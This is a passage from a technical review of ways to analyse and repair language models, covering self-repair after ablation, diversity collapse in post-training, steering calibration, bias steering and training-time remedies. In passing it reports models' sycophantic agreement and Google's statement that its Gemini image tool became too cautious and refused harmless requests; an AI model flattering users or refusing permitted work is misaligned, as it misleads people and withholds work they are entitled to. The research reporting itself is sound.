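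Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backups follow the same rule before and after a part is removed, which is a simpler explanation than backups that switch on only after a failure. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 30% of whatever the first one adds, so together they add 7. Deleting the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The second neuron seems to have compensated for 3 points of the loss, even though its rule did not change.

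To test this, they studied four models that judged statements as true or false. They changed the signal in one or two central neurons gradually, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then jump, while a constant counterweight should change along a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × signal

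Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as expected for a counterweight. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained between 65 and 91% of the variation in the results at two others, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task with one-word answers, so counterweights may not explain self-repair in longer replies.

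The backup and counterweight accounts are more alike than they sound. The backup heads in GPT-2 were not fully dormant, since they already contributed 0.57 before any removal. But the distinction matters for repairs, because a developer may need to delete a backup along with the main part, whereas deleting a counterweight from an intact model would strengthen the behaviour.

### Why finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

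A common way to locate a fact in a model, such as which sport an athlete plays, is to scramble the athlete's name in the prompt and then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, the fact seems to be in that layer. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this method also shows which layer to edit to change the fact, and found that it hardly does. After accounting for the choice of layer, they found that the location results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. This held for several editing methods.

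The result makes sense because restoring a layer's activations tests whether that layer is sufficient to pass on the right answer, whereas an edit succeeds if the new answer reaches the output, regardless of where the old one came from.

More recent experiments, including the steering trials on 3,000 questions described earlier, show similar gaps. In the study of sycophancy modes, the three modes were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing the directions for warmth had about 80 times as much effect at layer 22 as at layer 18.

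### Controls for a removal study

A removal study should compare its result with the removal of random parts of the same kind and number. When Nguyen and Tan removed a race subspace from Gemma 2B, the model rejected every applicant. Removing random dimensions had the same effect, so without this control they might have wrongly attributed the rejections to the loss of the race subspace. Matching the number of parts is not always enough, because some attention heads have much larger outputs than others. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the set they were studying, both in depth and in the damage caused by removal. After removing the studied set, they could rank a true backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 40% for the matched sets and 50% for guessing.

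The study should also remove suspected backups together with the main parts. Finding them requires a second search, since a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part while the model is intact. Gong and colleagues score each candidate by

growth = effect of removing it after the main parts are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

To check that the candidates cause the repair, a researcher can remove the main parts while holding the candidates at their original outputs. In GPT-2, holding the eight highest-scoring heads this way lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The method is less well proven elsewhere. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, growth and measured repair were usually positively correlated, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

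Researchers should also predict whether removing a part will increase or reduce the behaviour before they run the test. When Pandey projected the study's "sycophancy direction" out of Gemma-2-27B, sycophantic agreement rose from 10.5% to 100%, although anyone who had chosen that direction as a repair would have expected it to fall. Without a recorded prediction, researchers can easily count any large change as proof that they have found the right part.

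A useful prediction also includes the size of the expected change and the behaviours that should stay the same. For example, a developer might predict that deleting 20 chosen heads will lower the sycophancy rate on new prompts by at least 10 points and the acceptance rate for good corrections by no more than 2, and that deleting 20 matched random heads will lower neither rate. Pandey, who trained two models to be less sycophantic, similarly decided in advance how small a change in an internal measure would count as no change. Ahmad and colleagues chose their list of neurons and directions from the weights alone and did not revise it after the tests began, so they could not drop the ones that failed to fit.

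## Is there anything to remove when a model's answers become too alike?

Loss of diversity is harder to target than sycophancy, where researchers could name the behaviour they wanted to reduce. Each repeated answer may be good, and the problem is that other good answers have become rare. In the toy model with two plots, deleting the source of the common plot made the model produce only the other one. Whether a real model contains anything better to delete depends on how it loses variety and on what counts as variety, since the usual measures can give conflicting results.

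### How researchers measure variety

For long texts, researchers usually turn each answer into an embedding, a vector from a separate model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They then compute

mean embedding distance = 1 − average cosine over all pairs of answers

This value is near 0 when all the answers to a prompt mean about the same thing and near 1 when they have little in common.

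The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers, put the cosines in a K × K table, divide every entry by K, and find the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and show how the variation is shared out among independent directions. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they are all unrelated.

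If a model writes 16 stories, eight of them copies of one story and eight copies of an unrelated one, the mean pairwise distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If all 16 stories are different and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.47, the mean distance is still 0.53, but the Vendi score is about 7.7.

A third measure, word variety, is the number of different words and short phrases in the answers divided by the number expected for texts of that length. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that word variety can rise sharply while variety of meaning falls. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models. In one version's stories, word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while the mean embedding distance, which measures variety of meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

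Embeddings can also miss disagreement. "This tax is too high" and "this tax is too low" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used a classifier to check whether answers contradicted one another. On questions about contested values, the distance between the embeddings of the same model's answers fell by 78%, but its contradiction score hardly changed, from 1.09 to 1.04. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. The researchers could not tell whether the model still expressed a range of views or was merely inconsistent.

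### How a small preference becomes a large one

Preference training can reduce variety even if nothing in the model has gone wrong. It usually aims to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p_ref(y))

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y in the trained model, p_ref(y) is its probability before this training, and r(y) is the reward, a score that estimates how much people like the answer. The second sum is the KL divergence, which grows as p moves away from p_ref. The number β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement.

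At the best distribution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to p(y) must therefore be the same for every answer:

r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) − β = constant

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

so for any two answers a and b,

p(a)/p(b) = p_ref(a)/p_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose a model gives one story 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first earns 0.1 more reward. If β is 0.05, the ratio of their probabilities rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11. The probabilities become 92% and 8%, and the chance that two sampled stories differ falls from 48% to 15%.

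GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasise how quickly the exponential grows. At a β of 0.001, the same difference in reward would multiply the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, leaving effectively one story. They also point out that if both stories earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 1.5 however small β is, so equal rewards don't make a rare answer more likely. They conclude that the objective itself leads to collapse, whichever algorithm is used to optimise it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse more precisely to maximising average reward, which the KL term only opposes.

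No part of the network has to malfunction for this to happen. All it takes is a small preference that points the same way every time, and there is evidence that human raters have one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and checked whether the raters found the more typical answer more helpful. As a measure of typicality, they used the log-probability that a base model, one with no post-training, gave to the text. They modelled the reward as

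r(y) = true quality + α log p_ref(y)

and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Equal correctness doesn't guarantee equal quality, though. A typical answer may also be clearer, in which case some of this preference is reasonable.

Putting this reward into the formula for p(y) gives, for answers of equal true quality,

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

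If γ is 3, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.77 and 0.23. Training acts like a lower temperature applied to whole answers. The base model already gives typical answers higher probabilities and training only exaggerates the differences, so it doesn't need to create a "typicality part" that someone could later delete.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that most of the convergence was there before post-training. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples of good replies, including 30 that demonstrated metaphors on subjects outside the planned test. The model still favoured one metaphor for four of the five test subjects. They then added one odd metaphor per subject, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not use the sandwich metaphor and called time a river in 48% of its answers. When they instead added a metaphor the model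 already favoured, that metaphor's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the subject.

Fine-tuning can give a model a new favourite answer, as the sandwich became after five to seven copies. But the experiment makes it less likely that post-training adds a separate source of sameness that a developer could remove. Fine-tuning also doesn't always make a model's answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the human data they were meant to match, and that fine-tuning could bring models closer to that data whether their answers had been too varied or too alike.

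### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3 published the model after each stage of its training, so Karouzos and colleagues could track the loss of diversity from one stage to the next. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values, and drew 16 answers to every prompt.

All the versions were trained from one base model. The Think versions reason at length before they answer, and learned this from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct versions answer directly and learned from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero versions had only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over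 the tasks.

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The mean distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On a set of school mathematics problems, 16 answers amounted to 1.3 distinct ones.

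Reward sharpening can't be the main direct cause, because most of the loss in both versions came during fine-tuning on examples, before any reward was involved. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss in Think to its two teachers, whose narrow range of answers the model learned to copy. Rewards in the teachers' own training may have narrowed that range, but the study doesn't test this. It also can't fully separate the effect of the data from the order of training, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model. Variety had already fallen by 62 points when Instruct's fine-tuning began, and the broader examples brought 24 of those points back.

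RL-Zero kept its variety partly by improving less than Think did. Its versions solved 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Judges preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but they preferred RL-Zero's to the base model's only about half the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a base model gets a sum wrong in eight different ways and a trained model always gets it right, the answers have become more alike and nobody should want the old variety back. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from real narrowing by measuring the distance twice, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones:

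share of real narrowing = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

For example, if the distance falls from 0.20 to 0.08 overall and from 0.14 to 0.08 among correct answers, half of the loss is real narrowing.

| Task | Share of real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
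| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Restoring all the lost variety in HumanEval programs would therefore mostly bring back bugs. The study could not separate correct outputs from incorrect ones for stories and questions about values, where variety matters most, because these have no answer key.

Narrowing among correct answers can still make voting less useful. Voting, a common way to improve accuracy, means drawing many answers and taking the most frequent one. On the school mathematics problems, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, mainly because Think was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two versions that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for the version with twice as much variety among its correct answers, and by 7 points for the other.

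Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's visible reasoning was causing the sameness. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so the model had to answer at once. Their detailed results show that this restored variety in summaries but not on most tasks, although they report that it restored none on any task. The distance for summaries of online posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For news summaries it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 in the base model. The news summaries also became much worse, with a 48-point fall in how often a judge preferred them to a reference summary, so some of the new variety was probably bad writing. On the school mathematics problems, the distance stayed at about 0.05, while accuracy dropped by 18 points.

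### Can a prompt bring the variety back?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this experiment that collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning only through changes made while the model is in use. Using an empty reasoning section is a weak test of such a broad claim, and changing the prompt had already worked much better.

The prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* asks the model for five answers and the probability of each. The idea is that even if a model's most likely reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, its most likely reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. The researchers drew 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task and measured the mean embedding distance between answers, given here as a percentage.

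| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers in a list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, then five answers with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

When the prompt asked for probabilities, the variety of answers rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, averaged over the models. The method also recovered 66.8% of a base model's variety. People who compared pairs of answers also rated them as more different, and the average rating for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4.

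The probabilities may matter less than the method's name implies. Asking for a plain list accounts for 59 to 89% of the gain in the table, depending on the task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method's original prompt did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers allowed on simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original prompt. The best evidence in favour of the probabilities is the human ratings of stories, which barely changed with a plain list (2.74 to 2.76) but rose to 3.06 with a list that included probabilities.

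Either way, the general claim about inference is wrong. The missing jokes were still in the model, as the formula for p(y) predicts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the same formula that an answer with some probability before training keeps some afterwards. Yet Karouzos and colleagues are right that the weights still make the same joke the most likely, so a user who asks for one joke in the usual way will get it. A company could fix this by adding the longer request without the user seeing it and showing one answer at random, though the model would have to generate five answers each time.

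Other changes to the prompt also increase variety, at least by some measures. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string and then derive its answer from it. The company reports that this outperformed other methods on a diversity benchmark. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reworded requests for metaphors in five ways. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling images worked best, raising an embedding-based measure of variety from 13.8 to 44.8. But when a language model sorted the metaphors by their central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

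If a prompt can recover lost answers, perhaps an internal edit can too. A researcher could average a model's activations during requests for five jokes, subtract the average during requests for one, and add the difference when a user asks for a single joke. I would not expect this to recover all the lost answers, because a model writing a list has the earlier jokes in its context and can avoid repeating them, while a fixed vector doesn't contain that information.

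### Neurons that control randomness

The best evidence that a small part of a model controls how varied its outputs are comes from entropy neurons, a small group of neurons in the last layer. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that these neurons work through the model's final rescaling of its activations to a standard size, which is also one cause of self-repair. An entropy neuron adds a long vector in a direction that has almost no effect on any token's score. This makes the total longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it and the tokens' scores move closer together. The top token stays the same, but its probability falls. Suppose two tokens have scores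 2 points apart, which gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the neuron halves the scores, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27.

They found such neurons in models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. They gave GPT-2 Small passages whose second half repeated the first, so that it could predict the second half with confidence, and kept one neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average. This cut the entropy by up to 70%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where removing three of these neurons affected entropy far more than prediction accuracy.

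A handful of neurons can control how spread out a model's output distribution is, which shows that a property of a distribution can have a local control. But the strongest of these neurons increases the spread, so deleting it makes the model more predictable. A developer who wanted variety would have to make it more active.

Post-training also doesn't seem to change entropy neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, since earlier layers could activate the same neurons less strongly after post-training.

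The larger difficulty is that high entropy over tokens doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas. A model might start a metaphor about time with "Time is", "Time flows" or "Like a", each a third of the time, and mention a river in every case. Its first tokens would have high entropy even though the idea was always the same. In another model, the choice between a river and a thief might depend on a single token, while hundreds of others affect only the wording. Raising the entropy of every token would then change the wording much more often than the idea.

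Flatter probabilities would also cause more mistakes. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a serious error, a 100-token text has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. If flatter probabilities raise the chance per token to 1%, the chance for the whole text rises to about 63%. Raising the temperature has the same drawback.

The two kinds of spread often fall together. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token and the variety of complete answers both declined during reinforcement learning. But the correlation isn't reliable enough to base a repair on. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction tuning made models' multiple-choice answers more predictable in every case, but the variety of wording in their explanations rose in some cases and fell in others.

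### Steering answers apart

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found a collapse with a removable cause, but the researchers had introduced that cause themselves. They steered models towards using analogies, and at high strength the models began to repeat the word "imagine". In Gemma, the count rose from at most 2 to about 40. The steering vector contained a component along the direction that makes "Imagine" a likely next token. Projecting out that component reduced the repetition by 75 to 92% and left the analogies intact. This repetition occurred within one answer and was caused by one added vector, whereas collapse after post-training makes separate answers alike and involves no added vector.

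Steering can also increase variety as a side effect. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steered models towards better text, or towards a particular language, as they generated training data for languages with few written sources. The outputs generally became more varied when the prompt contained no examples. With examples in the prompt, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and in Gemma-2-27B, steering for quality in deeper layers sometimes reduced variety.

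There is a geometric reason to doubt that removing a fixed direction would do much better. Suppose two runs of a model on the same prompt have activations h₁ and h₂ at some layer. A fixed steering vector keeps them as far apart as before, and projecting out a direction v changes the difference between them to

(h₁ − h₂) − (v · (h₁ − h₂)) v

which is never longer than h₁ − h₂ and is usually shorter. Neither edit can move the runs apart at that layer, so any gain in variety has to come from how later layers respond. That can happen, for instance if the direction was suppressing alternatives, but the edit gives no assurance of it.

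Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*, avoid this limit by giving every run a different push. Their method, STARS, generates several answers in parallel. At each token it does the following:

1. Collect the activations h₁, …, h_N of the N runs at one layer.
2. Choose a vector vᵢ for each run, all of the same length and at right angles to one another, so that the shifted activations hᵢ + vᵢ span as large a volume as possible.
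3. Add the vectors and let each run produce its next token.

The volume is small when the activations point in similar directions, so maximising it makes the runs differ more. Zhu and colleagues report that this gave more varied outputs than ordinary sampling, with no loss of quality, when models wrote software test cases and proposed scientific ideas.

STARS suits this problem because it uses information about all the answers, and variety depends on how they relate to one another. For the same reason, it doesn't help someone who generates only one answer. It also removes nothing from the model. None of these studies found a direction whose removal restores the variety lost in post-training.

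### When different models give the same answer

Even if a developer made one model's answers highly varied, they might still resemble the answers of competing models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made this concern prominent by asking 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver, and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity.

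Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence and found a different pattern, with one dominant idea and many rare alternatives. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. They labeled 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models, in the same way and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. They also tested 11 other subjects, and the answers about time were among the least varied.

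They also object to how the original study measured similarity. It counted two answers as very similar if their embeddings had a cosine above 0.8, and showed that answers to unrelated prompts almost never do. But answers to the same prompt share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief, 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of their similarity is real. The same problem affects Fortier and colleagues' similarity scores, but not their counts of metaphors.

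Neither study compared the models with people. Human writers might also often compare time to a river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they didn't use the answers as a baseline.

Similarity between models is a property of the whole group, so editing one model can do little to reduce it. Suppose 25 models each compare time to a river 90% of the time. Two answers from different models would then both mention a river in 81% of cases. If one developer edits its model so that it never mentions a river, only 24 of the 300 pairs of models are affected, and the average across all pairs falls to about 75%. The edit would matter more if that model wrote most of the metaphors that people read. If every developer made the same edit, rivers would disappear,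 but the models might then converge on the next most common idea in the original data, that time is a thief.

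## What can be done instead of deleting a component?

Developers can't adjust the strength of a deletion. When Shapira and colleagues pruned a thousand weights, Llama's sycophancy rate fell from 57% to 38%, and a developer who wanted 10% would have had to look for more weights to delete. Developers can adjust many other repairs in small steps. They can also change how the model learns, or leave the model as it is and change the prompt or release a different version.

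### Choosing how strongly to steer

Steering is easy to adjust because its strength is a number. To reach a target rate of a behavior, a developer can measure the rate at several strengths on one set of prompts and pick the strength that comes closest without harming the model's other abilities. The developer can then measure the rate again on new prompts, since the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

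In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tried to control reasoning errors by steering, which worked in one model and failed in a closely related one. They built 470 test items on errors such as base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. They then measured the lure rate, or how often a model gives the tempting answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was vulnerable to three kinds of item, and on these its lure rate fell steadily from 69% at a steering strength of −5 to 31% at +5, with no incoherent replies. If the relationship is roughly linear, a developer who wanted a lure rate of 40% would choose a strength of about 2.6.

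Liu and Sreedhar then used the same procedure on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but reasons at length before it answers. They tried four layers. At layer 31, the lure rate varied within a 5-point range with no consistent trend, so they had no useful strength to choose. A linear classifier could still detect the relevant distinction in the activations.

One possible explanation is that a model that writes out its reasoning has many chances to correct for a constant push, but the study doesn't establish this. Liu and Sreedhar leave open the possibility that a push that varies during the reply, or acts on several layers, would work. The errors had nothing to do with demographic groups, but a developer should still expect to repeat the calibration for every new model and shouldn't assume it will succeed.

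The strength can also depend on the input. In the method of Cyberey and colleagues, whose formula appeared earlier, an input at position p along the gender direction moves to

new position = (1 + λ)p

so λ = −1 puts every input at zero and λ = −2 produces a mirror image. They measured bias as the typical difference between the probabilities that a model gave to "female" and "male" when asked about the gender in a sentence. With λ = −1, this fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

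The method also needed an adjustment before it worked on a new task, in which Qwen-1.8B had to fill in a pronoun for people such as a surgeon. Most of the new sentences lay on the female side of zero, including many for which the model was more likely to choose a male pronoun. Steering harder, at λ = −1.5, didn't help. Cyberey and colleagues then moved zero to the average position of a third of the new sentences. After this change, λ = −1.5 brought more answers close to neutral, and λ = −2 reversed the original leans, as the formula predicts. Affine editing also depends on a midpoint that suits the prompts.

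### Steering only when a detector fires

A constant push changes good answers as well as bad ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, therefore steer only when a detector predicts a biased answer:

1. Train a linear classifier to distinguish activations that lead to a stereotyped answer from those that lead to a neutral one.
2. Take 110 pairs of prompts that are identical except that one ends with a stereotyped answer and the other with a neutral one. Average the difference in activations to get a steering vector.
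3. While the model runs, add this vector at one middle layer if the classifier puts the probability of a neutral answer below 50%.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on BBQ, the benchmark of stereotype questions described earlier.

| | Accuracy | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.0% | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| Steering every answer | 62.2% | 0.7 | 3.1 |
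| Steering when the detector fires | 90.2% | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Steering every answer almost removed the bias on ambiguous questions but made the model less accurate, probably because the vector pushes the model towards "unknown", which is wrong for the half of BBQ where the text contains the answer. With the detector, the model kept most of the reduction in bias and became much more accurate. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.37% to 68.34%.

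These figures are impressive, but Li and colleagues trained the detector on four fifths of a collection that included all of BBQ, so its training data contained most of the test questions. On UnQover, which was not in the training data, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0%, while a rival prompt-based method reached 99.8%. When Llama-3-8B wrote free-form continuations of texts about social groups, its bias score fell only from 19.4 to 19.2. Vicuna-13B's score fell the most on that test, from 20.3 to 14.2.

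A detector that makes more mistakes on new prompts can also leave more of a gap uncorrected. Suppose a model offers one group of sellers $20 less on average, and steering adds $25 to an offer whenever the detector fires. If the detector fires for 80% of the disadvantaged sellers and 10% of the others, steering narrows the gap by 70% of $25, or $17.50, leaving $2.50. If it fires for 50% and 30% on a different kind of request, the gap narrows by only $5, leaving $15, and the model raises many offers that needed no correction.

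### Balancing a set of pictures

Image generators are the clearest example of why a developer can need to control the mix of outputs. If a generator draws a man in 90 of 100 pictures of "a doctor", no single picture is wrong. A developer who wants half of the doctors to be women needs a repair that changes how often the generator draws women.

In 2023, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues proposed a method called *Unified Concept Editing* that does this by changing weights. An image generator turns the words of a prompt into vectors, and certain layers multiply these by a matrix W before they influence the picture. To shift the doctors, the method replaces W with the matrix W′ that minimises

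Σ ‖W′c − v‖² over edited words + Σ ‖W′c − Wc‖² over protected words

Here c is a word's vector. For an edited word such as "doctor", the target is

v = W(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the vectors for attributes such as "man" and "woman", and the numbers α set how far to move towards each. The second sum discourages changes to other words. This is a least-squares problem, so a computer can solve it directly without retraining the generator. The developer then generates pictures, counts the men and women, adjusts the α values and repeats until the ratio is close to the target. With 100 pictures per round and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a count of 42 women would be unremarkable.

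A constant shift can balance a set of pictures because each one starts from different random noise. In a simple model, the noise is a random number x from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the picture shows a woman if x + s is above zero, where s is the shift. At s = −1.28, about 10% of the pictures show women, and at s = 0, half do. The shift moves every run by the same amount, and the results become more varied because the threshold now divides the runs evenly. At s = 1.28, about 90% show women, and the set is as lopsided as it was at −1.28.

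More recent work adjusts learned features. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Yingdong Shi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in image generators that affect attributes such as the gender of the people shown, then adjusted those features to change the mix. Adjusting a feature's strength gives some control over the gender ratio, whereas switching off a feature for "male" would leave the ratio to whatever the rest of the generator produces.

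Someone also has to choose the ratio. For pictures of doctors, the share of women could be one half, their share among doctors in some country, or their share in the whole population. No ratio suits every prompt. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating pictures of people after users posted results including German Second World War soldiers as people of colour. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

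The prompt "a doctor" leaves the person's appearance open, while "a German soldier in 1943" largely determines it. A balancing method therefore has to distinguish these two kinds of prompt, just as *FairSteer* has to detect when an answer is about to be biased. Testing only prompts such as "a doctor" and "a teacher" would not have revealed the problem with a rule that adds variety in every case.

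### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

The cheapest way to change a model's behaviour is to ask, so steering has to do something that a prompt can't. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two, along with fine-tuning, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the models bring each concept into their replies to ordinary requests. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 2 for three qualities: how well it included the concept, how well it answered the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

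score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 on the three qualities gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Steering therefore can't score well by forcing the bridge into a reply that ignores the question. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

Prompting scored best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with sparse autoencoder features did worse than steering with the difference between average activations. Only one steering method, the new ReFT-r1, could compete with prompting and fine-tuning, and it learns its vector from labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the conclusion that autoencoder features steer poorly. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, steering came close to fine-tuning with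 LoRA on the same benchmark. The features may have been adequate, and the difficulty may have been in choosing the right one.

*AxBench* tests whether a method can add an easily described concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to a model's output, and prompts are good at this. Getting a model to stop using information is harder. Instructions not to discriminate didn't prevent the racial gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, but affine editing mostly closed them. An instruction lowered Llama's sycophancy rate more than pruning did, but it also greatly reduced the model's general abilities. A general ranking of methods is therefore a poor guide to choosing one for a particular fault.

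The methods also need different kinds of access. Anyone who can use a model can change the prompt, including a company that rents the model over the internet. Steering usually requires access to the activations, and fine-tuning requires examples, computing time and a way to change the weights. Verbalized sampling, which addresses loss of variety, has the practical advantage of needing only a prompt.

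### Changing what the model learns

Instead of repairing a finished model, a developer can try to prevent the fault during training. Ordinary preference optimisation turns a small preference for typical answers into a large one, as the formula for p(y) showed. Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta proposed a remedy in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), which changes the pairs of answers that the model learns from:

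1. Draw several answers to the same prompt.
2. Score each answer for quality, and measure how much it differs from the others.
3. Among the good answers, choose the most unusual one as the answer to prefer.
4. Among the poor answers, choose the most common one as the answer to reject.

Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time. Six good ones mention a river, one good one mentions a thief, and three poor ones mention a clock. Standard training would use the highest-scoring metaphor, probably one about a river, as the preferred example. The modified method uses the thief metaphor as the preferred example and a clock metaphor as the rejected one, which makes a good but rare idea more likely. Lanchantin and colleagues reported that this method increased story diversity by about 75%, with quality similar to that of standard training.

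The method depends on the quality score. If the score rates confused metaphors as highly as original ones, the training will reward confusion for being rare. But the method fits the problem well, because diversity is a property of a set of answers, and the method compares answers with one another. Unlike prompting for a list, it also changes what a user gets from an ordinary request for one metaphor.

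Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 in work on "persona vectors" with Anthropic, is meant for training data that would teach a model a bad habit. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy, which researchers find by subtracting averages in the usual way. Surprisingly, the developer then adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, with

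h′ = h + c v

at one layer, and stops adding it when training is over. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains that the vector supplies a constant "dose" of the trait, so the optimiser has less reason to build the trait into the weights.

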